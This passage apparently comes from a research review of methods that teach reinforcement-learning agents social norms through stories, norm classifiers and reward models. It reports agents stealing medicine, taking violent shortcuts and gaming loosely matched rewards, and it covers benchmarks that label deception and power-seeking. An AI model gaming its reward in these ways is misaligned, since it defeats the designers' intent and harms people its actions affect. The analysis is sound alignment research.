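To simulate stories that include events the agent can't carry out, Harrison and colleagues removed one event at a time from the tree and retrained the agent. It still behaved acceptably in most cases, but it stole when the removed event was withdrawing money, buying strong medicine or buying weak medicine.

The invented numbers above show why. Suppose that paying no longer earns a bonus. An agent can then enter, queue, ask for the medicine, take it without paying and go home. That takes five steps and earns 5 + 3r, while the honest customer earns 4 + 3r. Skipping the payment is better by one point whatever the value of r. Raising the bonus for the other events doesn't help, because the thief collects those bonuses too.

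Ambiguous language caused similar trouble. Harrison and colleagues used software that represents words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. They matched events to actions whose descriptions had similar numbers. "Go to pharmacy" matched both going inside the pharmacy and going outside it, which did no harm because the agent could never do both at the same moment. But "buy strong drugs" matched both purchasing the medicine and picking it up, which amounted to stealing it. The agent stole the medicine unless the reward for purchasing it was large enough to make up for the extra step.

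These failures happen at events that have a quicker but unacceptable alternative, which is where the story's guidance is needed. A mistaken match for "leave the house" hardly matters because leaving a house has no dishonest shortcut.

A later experiment by Harrison and colleagues did use stories by the public. They used 60 crowdsourced accounts of a bank robbery to train the characters of Robbery World, a simulation with a robber called John, a teller called Sally, and the police. The characters have 97 possible actions between them. When the only reward was for reaching any ending, the police appeared and arrested John before he had taken anything. When the only reward was for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and walked out without dealing with anyone.

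When events were matched to actions by hand, Quixote's rewards led the characters to act out a robbery that followed one of the permitted sequences. Harrison and colleagues then had software do the matching, using three thresholds for how similar an event and an action had to be. The strictest left 3 permitted sequences, and the police disappeared from the robbery because the software had found no match for their actions. The middle threshold left 52 and worked well. The loosest left 2,936, but John earned rewards for many different events by showing Sally his gun. The simulation had no action for seeing, yet the software had to match "John sees Sally" with something.

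All three sets of behaviour passed the researchers' test, which checked whether the events recorded for the characters formed a permitted sequence. But the test used the same matches as the reward, so if the software records John as seeing Sally when he is really waving a gun, the test will contain the same error. Harrison and colleagues found the problem by looking at the actions, and acknowledged that most people would probably find them unnatural.

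### Story Shaping

Quixote needs dozens of stories for each task. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) uses only one and rewards the agent for making its world resemble the world of the story. Its agents play text games, in which the player reads a description of a place and types commands such as "go east".

The method represents the story's world and the game's world as knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. From "I drink coffee in the kitchen", a language-processing model extracts the facts that you drink coffee and that you are in the kitchen. These facts go into the story's graph before training starts. As the agent plays, another model builds the game's graph by answering questions such as "What am I carrying?" from the game's text.

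At each step, the agent receives

r′ = r + αrˢ + βrᵉ

where r is the game's own reward, rˢ is a fixed amount for each newly added fact that also appears in the story's graph, rᵉ is a bonus for discovering new things about the game, and α and β set how much the two bonuses count. If the agent drinks coffee, it adds a fact that matches the story and earns a bonus. Drinking a second cup adds no new fact, which prevents the kind of loop that Quixote avoids with its tree.

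Peng and colleagues first tried three games about everyday tasks: getting ready for work, buying clothes and seeing a doctor. They compared agents with and without a story in 20 test runs of each game. Agents with a story won as often as those without, but they took more steps, about 16 rather than 7 to get to work, 12 rather than 6 to buy clothes, and 19 rather than 14 to get medical help. In one clothes-shopping run where ChatGPT had written the story, the agent examined the clothes and tried them on before paying, while the agent without a story paid straight away.

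Agents with a story also did far better on the study's "commonsense score". For example, they scored 3.9 out of 4 when getting ready for work, against 0.4 for agents without one. But this score is the story bonus that the agents had trained to maximise, so a high score shows that the training worked but doesn't show that the behaviour was sensible.

Better evidence comes from human judges, who read transcripts from both agents and chose the one that showed more common sense and knowledge of social norms. In the game about getting ready for work, about 64 per cent chose the agent with a story and 9 per cent chose the other. The results for buying clothes were similar. For seeing a doctor, the lead was 54 per cent to 23 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The size of these leads is uncertain because each game had only a dozen or so judges. The judges also found neither agent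 consistently easier to understand, and some preferred the shorter routes because they were easier to follow.

These games tested common sense more than morality. In the published shopping example, even the agent without a story paid for its clothes, so the story wasn't needed to prevent stealing. Trying clothes on is sensible, but a customer who skips it harms no one else.

Peng and colleagues also gave agents stories about a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a tramp in a fantasy game. Judges compared an agent trained on a given character's story with one trained on a different character's, and between 58 and 73 per cent correctly identified which agent matched the given character. This is a success for game design, but it also shows the method will teach whatever conduct the story contains.

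The method worked fairly well even with stories that didn't fit the game. Peng and colleagues had ChatGPT write some stories after seeing only the opening of each game, and these mentioned things that didn't exist in the game, such as a directory of shops in the mall. The agents still completed every test game, and judges still found them more sensible than agents without stories when getting ready for work and buying clothes. An agent gets no reward for a fact it can't bring about, but it can still follow the rest of the story.

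### Matching events or matching the world

Quixote rewards events in an order that the stories allow, while Story Shaping deliberately ignores order and leaves the agent to discover what order the game requires. This makes Story Shaping more forgiving, because if the story puts breakfast before a shower, the agent can shower first and still collect both bonuses. Many norms, though, depend on order. A customer who goes to the counter and then stands in the queue hasn't waited their turn, but could end up with the same facts in the graph as one who queued first.

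Story Shaping's graph also records actions, so the contrast isn't absolute. Peng and colleagues include them partly because some actions leave nothing behind to describe. After someone drinks a coffee, for example, the coffee is gone, so the graph can only show that it was drunk by recording the action.

The number of stories also matters. From dozens of stories, Quixote can learn that people sometimes visit the doctor before the bank and sometimes after, and that some events are optional. From a single story, an agent can't distinguish a requirement from one person's habit. If the storyteller eats a Pop-Tart before work, the agent gets as much reward for eating a Pop-Tart as for taking a shower.

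Neither method penalizes the agent specifically for doing wrong. In Quixote, the agent loses one point for stealing, as it does for any other step outside the story, and avoids stealing only because the honest route earns more bonuses. In Story Shaping, an agent that did everything in the story and also insulted a shop assistant would lose nothing, unless the game itself deducted points. Because both methods teach the agent only what to include, it still has reason to take a shortcut that nobody mentioned whenever doing so doesn't forfeit a bonus.

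### Why these methods stayed small

The main obstacle is linking words to actions. Harrison and Riedl did this by hand in Pharmacy World, which was feasible for 13 events and a handful of actions. The linking is easier in text games, where everything is already in words. A robot in a real pharmacy would have to recognise from camera images that it had reached the end of a queue, and that the people in front of it were waiting rather than chatting.

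The designer also has to choose the size of the bonuses. Harrison and Riedl used a base of 10 in Pharmacy World, and the later experiment used a base of 2 in Robbery World, in both cases because the value worked in practice. They knew of no general rule for choosing the base. The pharmacy example shows that the right value depends on how many steps the dishonest route saves, which a designer may not know in advance.

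Each task also needs its own stories. At Li's rates, plot graphs for a thousand errands would cost between $36,000 and $80,000, which is modest. But someone must list the errands beforehand, and Scheherazade works only for situations where ordinary people broadly agree on the main events. People know what usually happens in a pharmacy, but few could describe the usual way to deal with a customer who collapses in the queue. The number of possible sequences also grows with the number of events. The 60 robbery stories produced about 350,000 sequences after the program had cleaned them up, most of them small variations in order, and every branch gives the agent more to explore.

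Even a perfect plot leaves out most of what a robot has to do. "She walked to the counter" is one sentence in a story, but a robot would need dozens of movements to do the same in a real building, and the story leaves out the pushchair she stepped around. Quixote's agent loses a point for every step between plot events, so it has an incentive to take the shortest route. This is harmless in an empty grid, but in a busy shop this hand-crafted reward for speed would bring back the problems that the stories were supposed to solve.

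### What came next

Scheherazade and Quixote are now mainly of historical interest. Much of their design was needed because computers read poorly at the time, whereas current language models can read an ordinary story without one-verb sentences or hand-corrected groups. Later researchers still tried to teach agents normal behaviour but mostly stopped using plots.

Wu and Lin, whose simulated robot comforted crying babies, also give robbing a pharmacy as an example of behaviour to prevent. They learned from general records of human behaviour because these are easier to collect than examples of people doing one particular task. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) presents GALAD, an agent for text games that uses specially trained language models to narrow its choices to actions that are socially acceptable in context. A bonus for following the plot, by contrast,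 leaves theft available and is meant to make other actions more rewarding.

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) keeps a running record of how well an agent has complied with written and unwritten norms. This record, called the agent's reputation, weights the rewards the agent receives, so past misconduct affects the reward for later actions. The paper tests the method in two experiments, one of them a traffic problem.

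Harrison (2024) still starts from stories in *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)*, a set of slides for an ethics workshop, but replaces the trip to the pharmacy with a trip to the grocery store and uses language models for the alignment. By then Harrison and Riedl had already moved away from plots. They and their colleagues trained the classifier in *Learning Norms from Stories* to evaluate a single described action, whichever errand it belongs to.

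## Judging single actions with classifiers trained on stories

A normative classifier takes a description of a single action, such as "He pushed to the front of the queue", and estimates whether the behaviour conforms to social norms or violates them. Because it judges each action separately, it can be used for a robot in a post office as well as one in a pharmacy. It can also penalise an action, which bonuses for following a story's plot can't do.

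In *Practical AI Value Alignment Using Stories*, Nahian (2023) argues that values change, which makes them hard to learn by imitating people. A separate classifier should be easier to keep up to date, since designers can retrain it on newer text without changing the reward for each task.

### Learning from Goofus and Gallant

The 2019 study *Learning Norms from Stories* took its examples from Goofus and Gallant, the comic strip about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one. The character who performs an action determines its label, so Gallant's actions count as normative, meaning that they fit what society expects, and Goofus's count as non-normative. The researchers used half of the 1,387 sentences for training and half for testing.

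One of the classifiers was based on BERT, a language model that Google designed to analyse text rather than write it. Before any training on the comic, it classified 61.4 per cent of the test sentences correctly, not far above guessing. After fine-tuning, or further training on a small specialised set of examples, it reached 90.8 per cent, which is about 64 mistakes in roughly 690 sentences. Human raters agreed with the comic only 81.8 per cent of the time.

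The correct answer was whatever the strip's writers intended, and the classifier was trained on hundreds of their examples, so its result doesn't make it a better judge of conduct than the raters.

The same research group has since published the collection, with some newer tests, in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025). They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a model couldn't simply look for "Goofus". BERT, trained on 832 sentences and tested on 555, scored 94 per cent. An off-the-shelf sentiment model scored only 62 per cent on the same test, so BERT must be using more than a cheerful or gloomy tone.

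The 94 per cent may be an overestimate, though. Nahian and colleagues also trained classifiers on the 819 panels for which they had usable pictures. The best text classifier scored 73 per cent, the best picture classifier 72 per cent, and one that used both 77 per cent. The text classifier had 655 training sentences instead of 832, which seems too small a reduction to explain a fall of 21 points. Some of the gap probably comes from which strips ended up in each test.

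### Plotto and science fiction

A classifier for agents has to work on behaviour that the comic never shows, so the 2019 study also tested its classifiers on summaries of science fiction plots and on plot points from *Plotto*, a 1928 catalogue of story situations by the novelist William Wallace Cook. Both contain far more adult problems than the comic, which is about sharing and tidying up.

Accuracy on these two collections reached 83 and 85 per cent. Training on the comic helped, but in the 2019 results, scores that high appear only after the classifier had also been fine-tuned on labelled examples from the new collections. A 2021 paper by members of the same group nevertheless described the results as "zero-shot", meaning that the classifier had no training on the new material.

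The researchers also removed some of the hardest material before testing. They left out offensive events from *Plotto* and items on which human raters disagreed. A test needs agreed answers, and nobody wants to make raters read racist plots, but these exclusions raise the score. Suppose raters disagreed about a fifth of the items, and the classifier would have matched the majority on half of those. A score of 85 per cent on the remaining items would then be 78 per cent on the whole collection. An agent in the world can't skip the disputed cases. *Plotto*, published in 1928, is also likely to be most offensive where norms have since changed, which is where a designer most needs to know what the classifier has learned.

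### From a judgement to a change in behaviour

The simplest way to use a classifier is to add its score to the reward. If r is the task reward and s is the classifier's score for the action, the agent trains on

r′ = r + ws

where the weight w sets how much acceptability counts. Say that a post office robot loses 1 point of task reward by stopping to help a customer, and the classifier gives helping a score of 0.5. The robot gains by helping only if 0.5w is more than 1, so w must be above 2. With w = 3, each act of help brings a net gain of half a point, and a robot that can find endless customers to help may never stamp another form. Plot bonuses can cause the same problem.

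Policy shaping leaves the task reward as it is and adjusts the agent's choice of action instead. Suppose the agent's policy gives a 0.7 probability to taking medicine without paying and 0.3 to paying for it, while the classifier rates the acceptability of these actions at 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each pair gives

stealing: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
paying: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

These add up to 0.34, so dividing each by 0.34 gives probabilities of about 0.21 for stealing and 0.79 for paying. The agent's task training still favours stealing, but the agent will now usually pay.

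Policy shaping acts before the agent does, so it can steer the agent away from a wrong action the first time. An agent that learns from a penalty has to do the wrong thing at least once to discover the penalty. But a reward comes after the action and can take the consequences into account, while policy shaping can use only the action's description.

### A playground, a bank robbery and a post office

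In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Nahian, Frazier and colleagues connected the Goofus and Gallant classifier to agents in three small text games. In the first, a child can help or annoy teammates while getting ready for a team game. In the second, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the violent route, which involves beating an informant and shooting the robbers, is shorter than the peaceful one. In the third, a post office clerk earns points for stamping forms, and stopping to help people leaves fewer chances to earn them.

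The classifier judges a sentence describing the action, and the wording of that sentence could decide the result. To avoid choosing the wording themselves, Nahian and colleagues recruited 50 crowd workers to describe the actions and kept three descriptions of each. The game picked one of the three at random each time.

The experiment compared an ordinary agent, trained only on the task reward, with three others. One multiplied the task reward by the classifier's "normative" score. Another multiplied it by the normative score minus the non-normative score, so a reward became a penalty when the non-normative score was higher. The third used policy shaping.

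In the robbery, the ordinary agent learned the violent route. The two agents with multiplied rewards almost always took the peaceful one, and the policy-shaping agent took it more than half the time. All the agents stopped the robbery and earned the full task reward. In the post office, the agents with multiplied rewards hardly helped anyone. The policy-shaping agent was two to six times as likely to perform kind actions as the others, but its task score was about 40 per cent of the best agent's.

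Nahian and colleagues suggest that the classifier's reward was too small to make up for the points lost by helping, but their formulas suggest a simpler reason. Helping a customer earns no task reward, and zero multiplied by any score is zero, so these agents could never earn anything by helping. Multiplication worked in the robbery because the actions that completed the task were themselves either violent or peaceful. Adding the score, as in the formula above, would at least have given the clerk some reward for helping.

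The paper's version of policy shaping multiplies raw scores, which can be negative, rather than probabilities. If the policy gives an action a score of −2 and the classifier gives it −1, the product is +2, so an action that both scored negatively becomes more likely.

The classifier's confidence was also much lower here than in the comic. Its average scores for shooting the robbers were 0.32 for normative and 0.29 for non-normative, almost the same as for persuading them to surrender (0.31 and 0.29). It rated making fun of others as clearly normative (0.32 against 0.20) and walking south as non-normative. The wording of the descriptions also affected how an agent behaved. When Nahian and colleagues used one set of descriptions at a time instead of mixing all three, and changed nothing else in the game, the agent strongly preferred the peaceful route with two of the sets but mixed peaceful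 and violent actions with the third.

The playground result is hard to interpret because the paper's definition of "normative" behaviour included any action that was off the shortest route and didn't lose the game. Two of the agents spent about 40 per cent of their actions on such behaviour, but an agent that wandered around looking at things would also have scored well.

### ETHICS

The comic strip has fewer than 1,400 sentences, so it inevitably leaves gaps. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea on a much larger scale with ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples. The examples cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality, the paper's term for the standards that most people accept intuitively.

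For the commonsense part, crowd workers wrote about 10,000 short first-person scenarios. Each worker described one thing that was clearly wrong and another that wasn't. About 11,000 more came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement, and avoided subjects such as mercy killing.

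RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT trained on about ten times as much text, did best on the ordinary commonsense test, scoring 90.4 per cent. It scored 63.4 per cent on a harder test, filtered to remove examples that models could solve from superficial cues, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The gap suggests that a good part of the first score came from telltale words.

For well-being, models learned to score how pleasant a situation is from people's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula. These scores can be unreliable as rewards. One model scored "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7, so an agent trained on its scores could gain more reward by rephrasing its situation than by improving it. The model also scored winning $100,000 slightly above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident for the speaker.

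### Jiminy Cricket

A year later, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this kind of knowledge could restrain an agent in a game. The researchers used 25 text adventures from the 1980s by the company Infocom. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labeling every morally significant action. They rated harmful actions from 1 to 3 for severity, with attempted theft at 1, theft at 2 and murder at 3. The agents never saw these labels during ordinary training, so the researchers could use them to score the agents.

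The games' own rewards are a poor guide to moral behaviour. In walkthroughs by expert players, the students labelled 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points as immoral. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives no reward for helping an old man.

The agent, called CALM, used the language model GPT-2 to suggest commands and then learned by trial and error which were worth most. Hendrycks and colleagues added a RoBERTa model trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. Whenever its immorality score for a command passed a threshold, they subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of the command's value:

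Q′ = Q − 10 if the classifier flags the command, and Q′ = Q otherwise

Q is the original estimate, and subtracting 10 was enough in practice to ban the command.

The average immorality score per game fell by 39 per cent, from 3.13 to 1.90, while the share of the game's points that the agent won barely changed, from 3.68 to 3.64 per cent. The immorality score fell in 22 of the 25 games, but *Starcross* and *Moonmist* account for about half of the total reduction, and in *Starcross* the agent was making no progress with or without the classifier.

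The paper concludes that the classifier improved behaviour without sacrificing performance, but CALM won less than 4 per cent of the points, so it had little performance to lose. An expert who finishes a game has an immorality score of about 14, which suggests that the later puzzles often require actions labelled as wrong. An agent good enough to reach those puzzles would have to choose between following the classifier and scoring points far more often than CALM did.

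When Hendrycks and colleagues simulated a perfect classifier by replacing RoBERTa's predictions with the students' labels, immorality fell to 0.13 and the agent still won 3.52 per cent of the points. So most of the harm that remained with RoBERTa came from its mistakes, not from situations where the agent had no decent option.

They also tried subtracting half a point from the reward for each flagged action. Immorality fell less, to 2.15, and even with the students' labels it fell only to 1.26. This favours policy shaping, but the comparison is uneven because the penalties differ so much in size. Finding a treasure can make up for losing half a point of reward, but almost never for the 10 points that policy shaping deducts from an action's estimated value.

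These agents are now outdated, but researchers still use the games. GALAD, the agent in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, was built using them. *Persona Dynamics* (2025) compared agents on them, using a personality classifier to constrain each agent's choices. It reported scores for only 15 games, because agents of every personality scored nothing in more than 90 per cent of their attempts at the other ten. *TextQuests* (2025) used the same 25 games and their moral labels to test large language models, which play much better than CALM and so reach choices that it never did.

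### MACHIAVELLI

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, from 2023, avoids the problem of agents getting stuck because its 134 text games offer a list of choices in each scene. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes, labeled for deception, killing, stealing, power-seeking and other conduct.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested old and new methods on ten of these games. An agent trained only to score points won 29.7 per cent of the available points and committed 62 per cent more violations than an agent choosing at random. The benchmark's original "artificial conscience" lowers the estimated value of flagged actions during training, much as in Jiminy Cricket. With it, the agent won 27.7 per cent of the points and committed 6 per cent more violations than the random agent.

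Mujtaba and colleagues wanted a method that works on an agent after training. They trained a separate classifier for each type of conduct and mixed its preferences with the agent's own:

new probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

With α = 0.5, mixing gives stealing a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4 in the earlier example, and paying 0.6. Multiplying gave 0.21 and 0.79. Mixing changes the probabilities less, and even if the classifier assigned stealing a probability of 0, mixing would only lower stealing to 0.35.

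They also used the classifiers to encourage violations. The table compares the results. Each row for a steered agent is an average over several agents, each steered on one type of conduct.

| Agent | Points won (%) | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Steered away from violations, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
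| Steered towards violations, α = 0.2 | 19.3 | 108 |
| Steered away from violations, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered away from violations, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 |
| Steered towards violations, α = 0.8 | 14.4 | 110 |

Most of the fall in total violations from 162 to 100 can't be credited to the classifiers' moral knowledge. In the backward runs at α = 0.2, agents steered towards violations committed almost as few as agents steered away from them, and lost just as many points. Mixing in a second set of preferences seems to push the agent towards random play whatever those preferences are. This makes it doubtful that the fall is a benefit of steering and the lost points its drawback, as Mujtaba and colleagues present them.

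The classifiers clearly affect the conduct they target. At α = 0.8, agents steered away from killing scored 74 for killing, and agents steered towards it scored 144. For deception, the scores were 71 and 159. But reducing one harm can increase another, because lying is often the alternative to murder in these games. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing tended to increase as deception decreased, and vice versa.

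On these averages, the older method looks better, since the agent with a conscience achieved most of the reduction while losing only 2 points. Unlike the newer method, though, it requires retraining whenever the values change. Results also differed widely between games. For the agent trained only for points, the standard deviation of the killing score across the ten games was larger than its average.

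Accuracy is a poor guide to how such classifiers behave in use, because wrongdoing is rare. The killing classifier was right 92.5 per cent of the time and caught 94 per cent of killings. But only about 100 of some 20,000 choices involved killing, so even a low rate of false alarms produced far more false alarms than correct ones. The paper's figures imply that about one alarm in nine was correct. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because a false alarm in a game only makes the agent more cautious. A pharmacy robot that treated eight harmless actions as violent for every violent one would have trouble with ordinary tasks such as handing over a prescription.

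### What a single sentence leaves out

"He took the medicine from the counter and left" describes a theft only if the man hasn't paid. No classifier can determine that from the sentence alone, however well it has learned society's norms. The Jiminy Cricket classifier had even less context. Its input was the word "I" followed by the command, such as "I take lamp", with nothing about where the lamp was or who owned it.

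The ETHICS dataset is meant to teach models how context changes moral judgments. The paper introducing it gives the example that people may usually take a penny lying in the street but shouldn't take cash from a wallet lying there. The dataset's examples, however, put everything relevant into the text. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, on the assumption that a firefighter would have mentioned the fire. That's a fair assumption about human writers, who tend to mention whatever is unusual. A program that turns a robot's movements into sentences won't mention unusual circumstances unless someone designs it to.

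Some actions are partly good and partly bad, even when fully described. Nahian and colleagues give the example of a boy in the comic who says, "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Breaking the camera was bad but owning up was good, and their classifier had trouble with the combination. A single score can only average the two or reflect one of them. If the score is negative, an agent trained on it would learn not to confess, because once the camera is broken, confessing is the only part the agent can still choose.

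Omissions are even harder to judge. In one Jiminy Cricket scene, the player comes across someone who needs help. A classifier can flag a sentence about stealing from the victim, but walking away produces only "I go north", which is innocent almost everywhere else in the game.

Ideally, a classifier would at least report low confidence in such cases, so that the agent could stop and ask. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 scenarios over which Reddit users had split. Their models, trained only on clear cases, had learned little about which cases are difficult. Given a disputed scenario and a clear one picked at random, RoBERTa-large was less certain about the disputed one in 69 per cent of pairs and the other models in under 60 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent.

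Giving a classifier more context can help, but it doesn't always help a small model. The MACHIAVELLI classifiers read the scene as well as the proposed action, which lets them distinguish taking one's own lamp from taking a neighbour's. In the 2025 work on Goofus and Gallant, classifiers had to name the principle that an action upheld or violated, such as responsibility. They gave one of two accepted answers 75 per cent of the time, whether they read a full description of the scene or only the action. Nahian and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted the classifiers.

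General-purpose language models can process much longer scenes, and their choices depend on what those scenes contain. In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 12 models play an android in scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. Nine of them made significantly different choices when given the full scene, with pictures, dialogue and memory, than when given a short text version of the same dilemma.

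In a simpler text test, each of the 12 models was willing to sacrifice an android to save a human at least 94 per cent of the time. When they had to shoot another android to get information needed for human safety, seven of the 12 usually refused, and GPT-4o mini went from always putting the human first to never doing so. Li and colleagues call this inconsistent, but the models may have been responding to a real moral difference, since many people who would let one person die to save another would refuse to shoot somebody for information.

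The benchmark's labels show how much the score for a single action can depend on who assigns it. In the corresponding scene from the game, the raters gave shooting the android +1 for harmlessness, because the information gained would help protect humans, and gave refusing to shoot −1. Other raters, if asked whether the android should count among those harmed, could reasonably have reversed both scores.

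## Reward models trained on unlabelled text

The classifiers trained on comic strips and on ETHICS needed someone to label which actions were wrong. Fan and colleagues' method, reward-based scaling, needs no labels. It treats a document's actual continuation as better than text taken from elsewhere, and it can use any document on the web.

### From web pages to comparisons

The method joins documents into one stream and cuts it into chunks of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each chunk are the prefix, and the other 1,024 are its continuation. The reward model takes a prefix and a continuation and outputs a score.

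In a batch of 32 chunks, the program scores every prefix with every continuation. For each prefix it counts the real continuation as chosen and the other 31 as rejected, so one batch gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons that nobody has to read. Training then uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as it would for human judgements. The loss for each comparison is

loss = log(1 + exp(−gap))

where the gap is the chosen score minus the rejected score.

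For example, a batch might contain two chunks, one about the volume of a box and one about light bouncing off a mirror. If the box prefix scores 1.0 with its own continuation and −0.5 with the mirror one, the gap is 1.5. If the mirror prefix scores 0.3 with its own continuation and 0.5 with the box one, the gap is −0.2. The losses are 0.20 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.50. The model scores the wrong continuation higher for the mirror prefix, and the next update will give that gap about three times as much weight as the other.

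The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so the scores could drift to any size. To prevent this, Fan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores. For each prefix, they add the square of the chosen score to the average square of the rejected scores, then average over the batch and multiply by a small constant. Before that multiplication, the penalty in this example is about 0.8, and it would be about 20,000 if every score were 100 higher. The penalty also discourages very large gaps, which is useful because some of the comparisons are bad, as a continuation from another page may fit the prefix quite well.

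### Eleven million tokens of mathematics

Fan and colleagues trained on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text, which is only about 7,000 chunks, or roughly 220,000 comparisons in batches of 32. The text is not narrative. One sample page lists problems about the diagonals of boxes and rooms, and another is a forum discussion of the path that light takes. They chose mathematics so that they could easily separate results on the subject of the training text from results on everything else, and they expect the method to work on any kind of document. Their experiments test whether raw text can train a reward model at all, but don't show what a reward model would learn from stories.

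The main test was RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores better answers to a question above worse ones. Training a Llama language model with 3 billion parameters raised the overall score by up to 7.7 points, with gains of up to 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety, which includes refusing dangerous requests. It is surprising that training on pages about cuboids improved the safety score. Each figure is the highest reached during training, so the gains may not all belong to the same version of the model.

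These gains are measured from a model with an untrained scoring head, so the layer that produces the score still held random numbers. Most questions on RewardBench 2 offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25. Training raised the Llama model's score by 7.7 points, from about 28.5 to 36.2. Skywork-Reward-V2, a supervised reward model of the same size trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, scores 74.7.

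The best model trained on web text scored 57.0. It started from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions, which normally involves examples of good answers. The model had therefore probably learned some of what people want from an answer before it saw any of Fan and colleagues' text. The Llama model had no such training, so its score of 36.2 shows more clearly what the web pages contributed.

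The paper stresses that its models rank well among others of similar size. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, came third out of only four models in its group on RewardBench 2.

### What made the training work

The best overall gain rose from 1.0 point with 8 chunks per batch to 6.7 with 16 and 7.7 with 32. In a larger batch, each chunk is compared with more alternatives, and the total number of comparisons grows almost with the square of the batch size. The gain on safety was largest with 16 chunks, at 8.3 points, so the benefit of going from 16 to 32 was mostly in mathematics.

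Cutting chunks in the middle of sentences produced an overall gain of 7.7 points, compared with 0.8 for cutting only at the ends of sentences. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard the wrong continuations were to rule out, rather than to grammar revealing how a half-finished sentence continues. To respect sentence boundaries, their program had to discard many stretches of text, so the chunks left in a batch came from unrelated pages and the wrong continuations were easy to spot. Without that restriction, many chunks in a batch came from the same page, and the model had to distinguish a passage's real continuation from text a few paragraphs away.

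The quality of the pages mattered too. A better-filtered collection of mathematical text gave 7.7 points, against 5.3 for a rougher one.

The penalty on large scores made little difference on the benchmark, where the overall gain without it was 6.4 points. It mattered more for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. On primary-school word problems, the penalty roughly doubled the improvement over an untrained head, from 2.8 points to more than 5. Without it, selection worked best with a handful of answers and declined as N grew, eventually doing worse than choosing at random.

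### Selecting answers and training policies

Fan and colleagues tried best-of-N selection with up to 32 answers per question. The Llama reward model barely helped when the smallest language model wrote the answers, but it helped more with larger language models. The Qwen reward model gave clearer improvements and in a few cases matched or beat one of two Skywork models, though Skywork was still better in most settings.

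One of those cases was ToxiGen, which the paper counts as a safety test. The task is to say whether a statement is hateful. Selecting the right answers shows that the reward model can help a language model recognise hateful text, but not that it rewards decent behaviour.

They also used the scores to train policies. For each question, the policy wrote eight answers, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. This method only compares scores for the same question, which suits a Bradley–Terry reward. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each policy answered correctly. MATH consists of competition problems, and GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems.

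| Reward used in training | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained scoring head | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The reward model trained on web text and the untrained head both compare well with the supervised reward models. On MATH, the smaller policy improved by 15.2 points with the web-text reward and by 13.1 points with an untrained, random head on the same Qwen model, so training on web pages added 2.1 points. In the other three columns it added about a point or less. With roughly 1,300 questions in the GSM8K test, chance could produce differences of that size.

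Surprisingly, even a random head helps. Its input is Qwen's internal representation of the answer, which already contains a lot of information about the text, so a random weighting might happen to favour answers that are complete or properly laid out. The paper also reports each policy's best test score over five passes through the training questions, which slightly inflates the score of every trained policy. Training on web text still improved the reward in all four settings, but comparing only the first and third rows of the table would greatly overstate its effect.

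The method may be more useful as a first stage before training on preference comparisons. When Fan and colleagues trained the Llama model on a mixture of curated comparisons, it gained 6.5 points on RewardBench 2. When they started from the version already trained on web text, it gained 10.4 points, and the gain on safety was 24.4 points instead of 8.1. Starting from Llama's instruction-following version gave the largest overall gain, 13.1 points.

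*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) also trains on unlabelled text before using labels. The model first learns to write two different answers to each prompt, with no indication of which is better, and then learns from preference labels to pick the better one. It scored 11 points higher on the original RewardBench than an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences. Both methods use unlabelled text to get more out of the labels, but they still need labels.

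How much money unlabelled text saves depends on who would otherwise do the labelling. Fan and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4o write and judge all the answers in a widely used collection of about 850,000 preference pairs would cost around $5,700. That is a small sum for a laboratory. Raw text has a bigger advantage when machine judgements aren't good enough and people would have to be paid instead.

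### What the score measures

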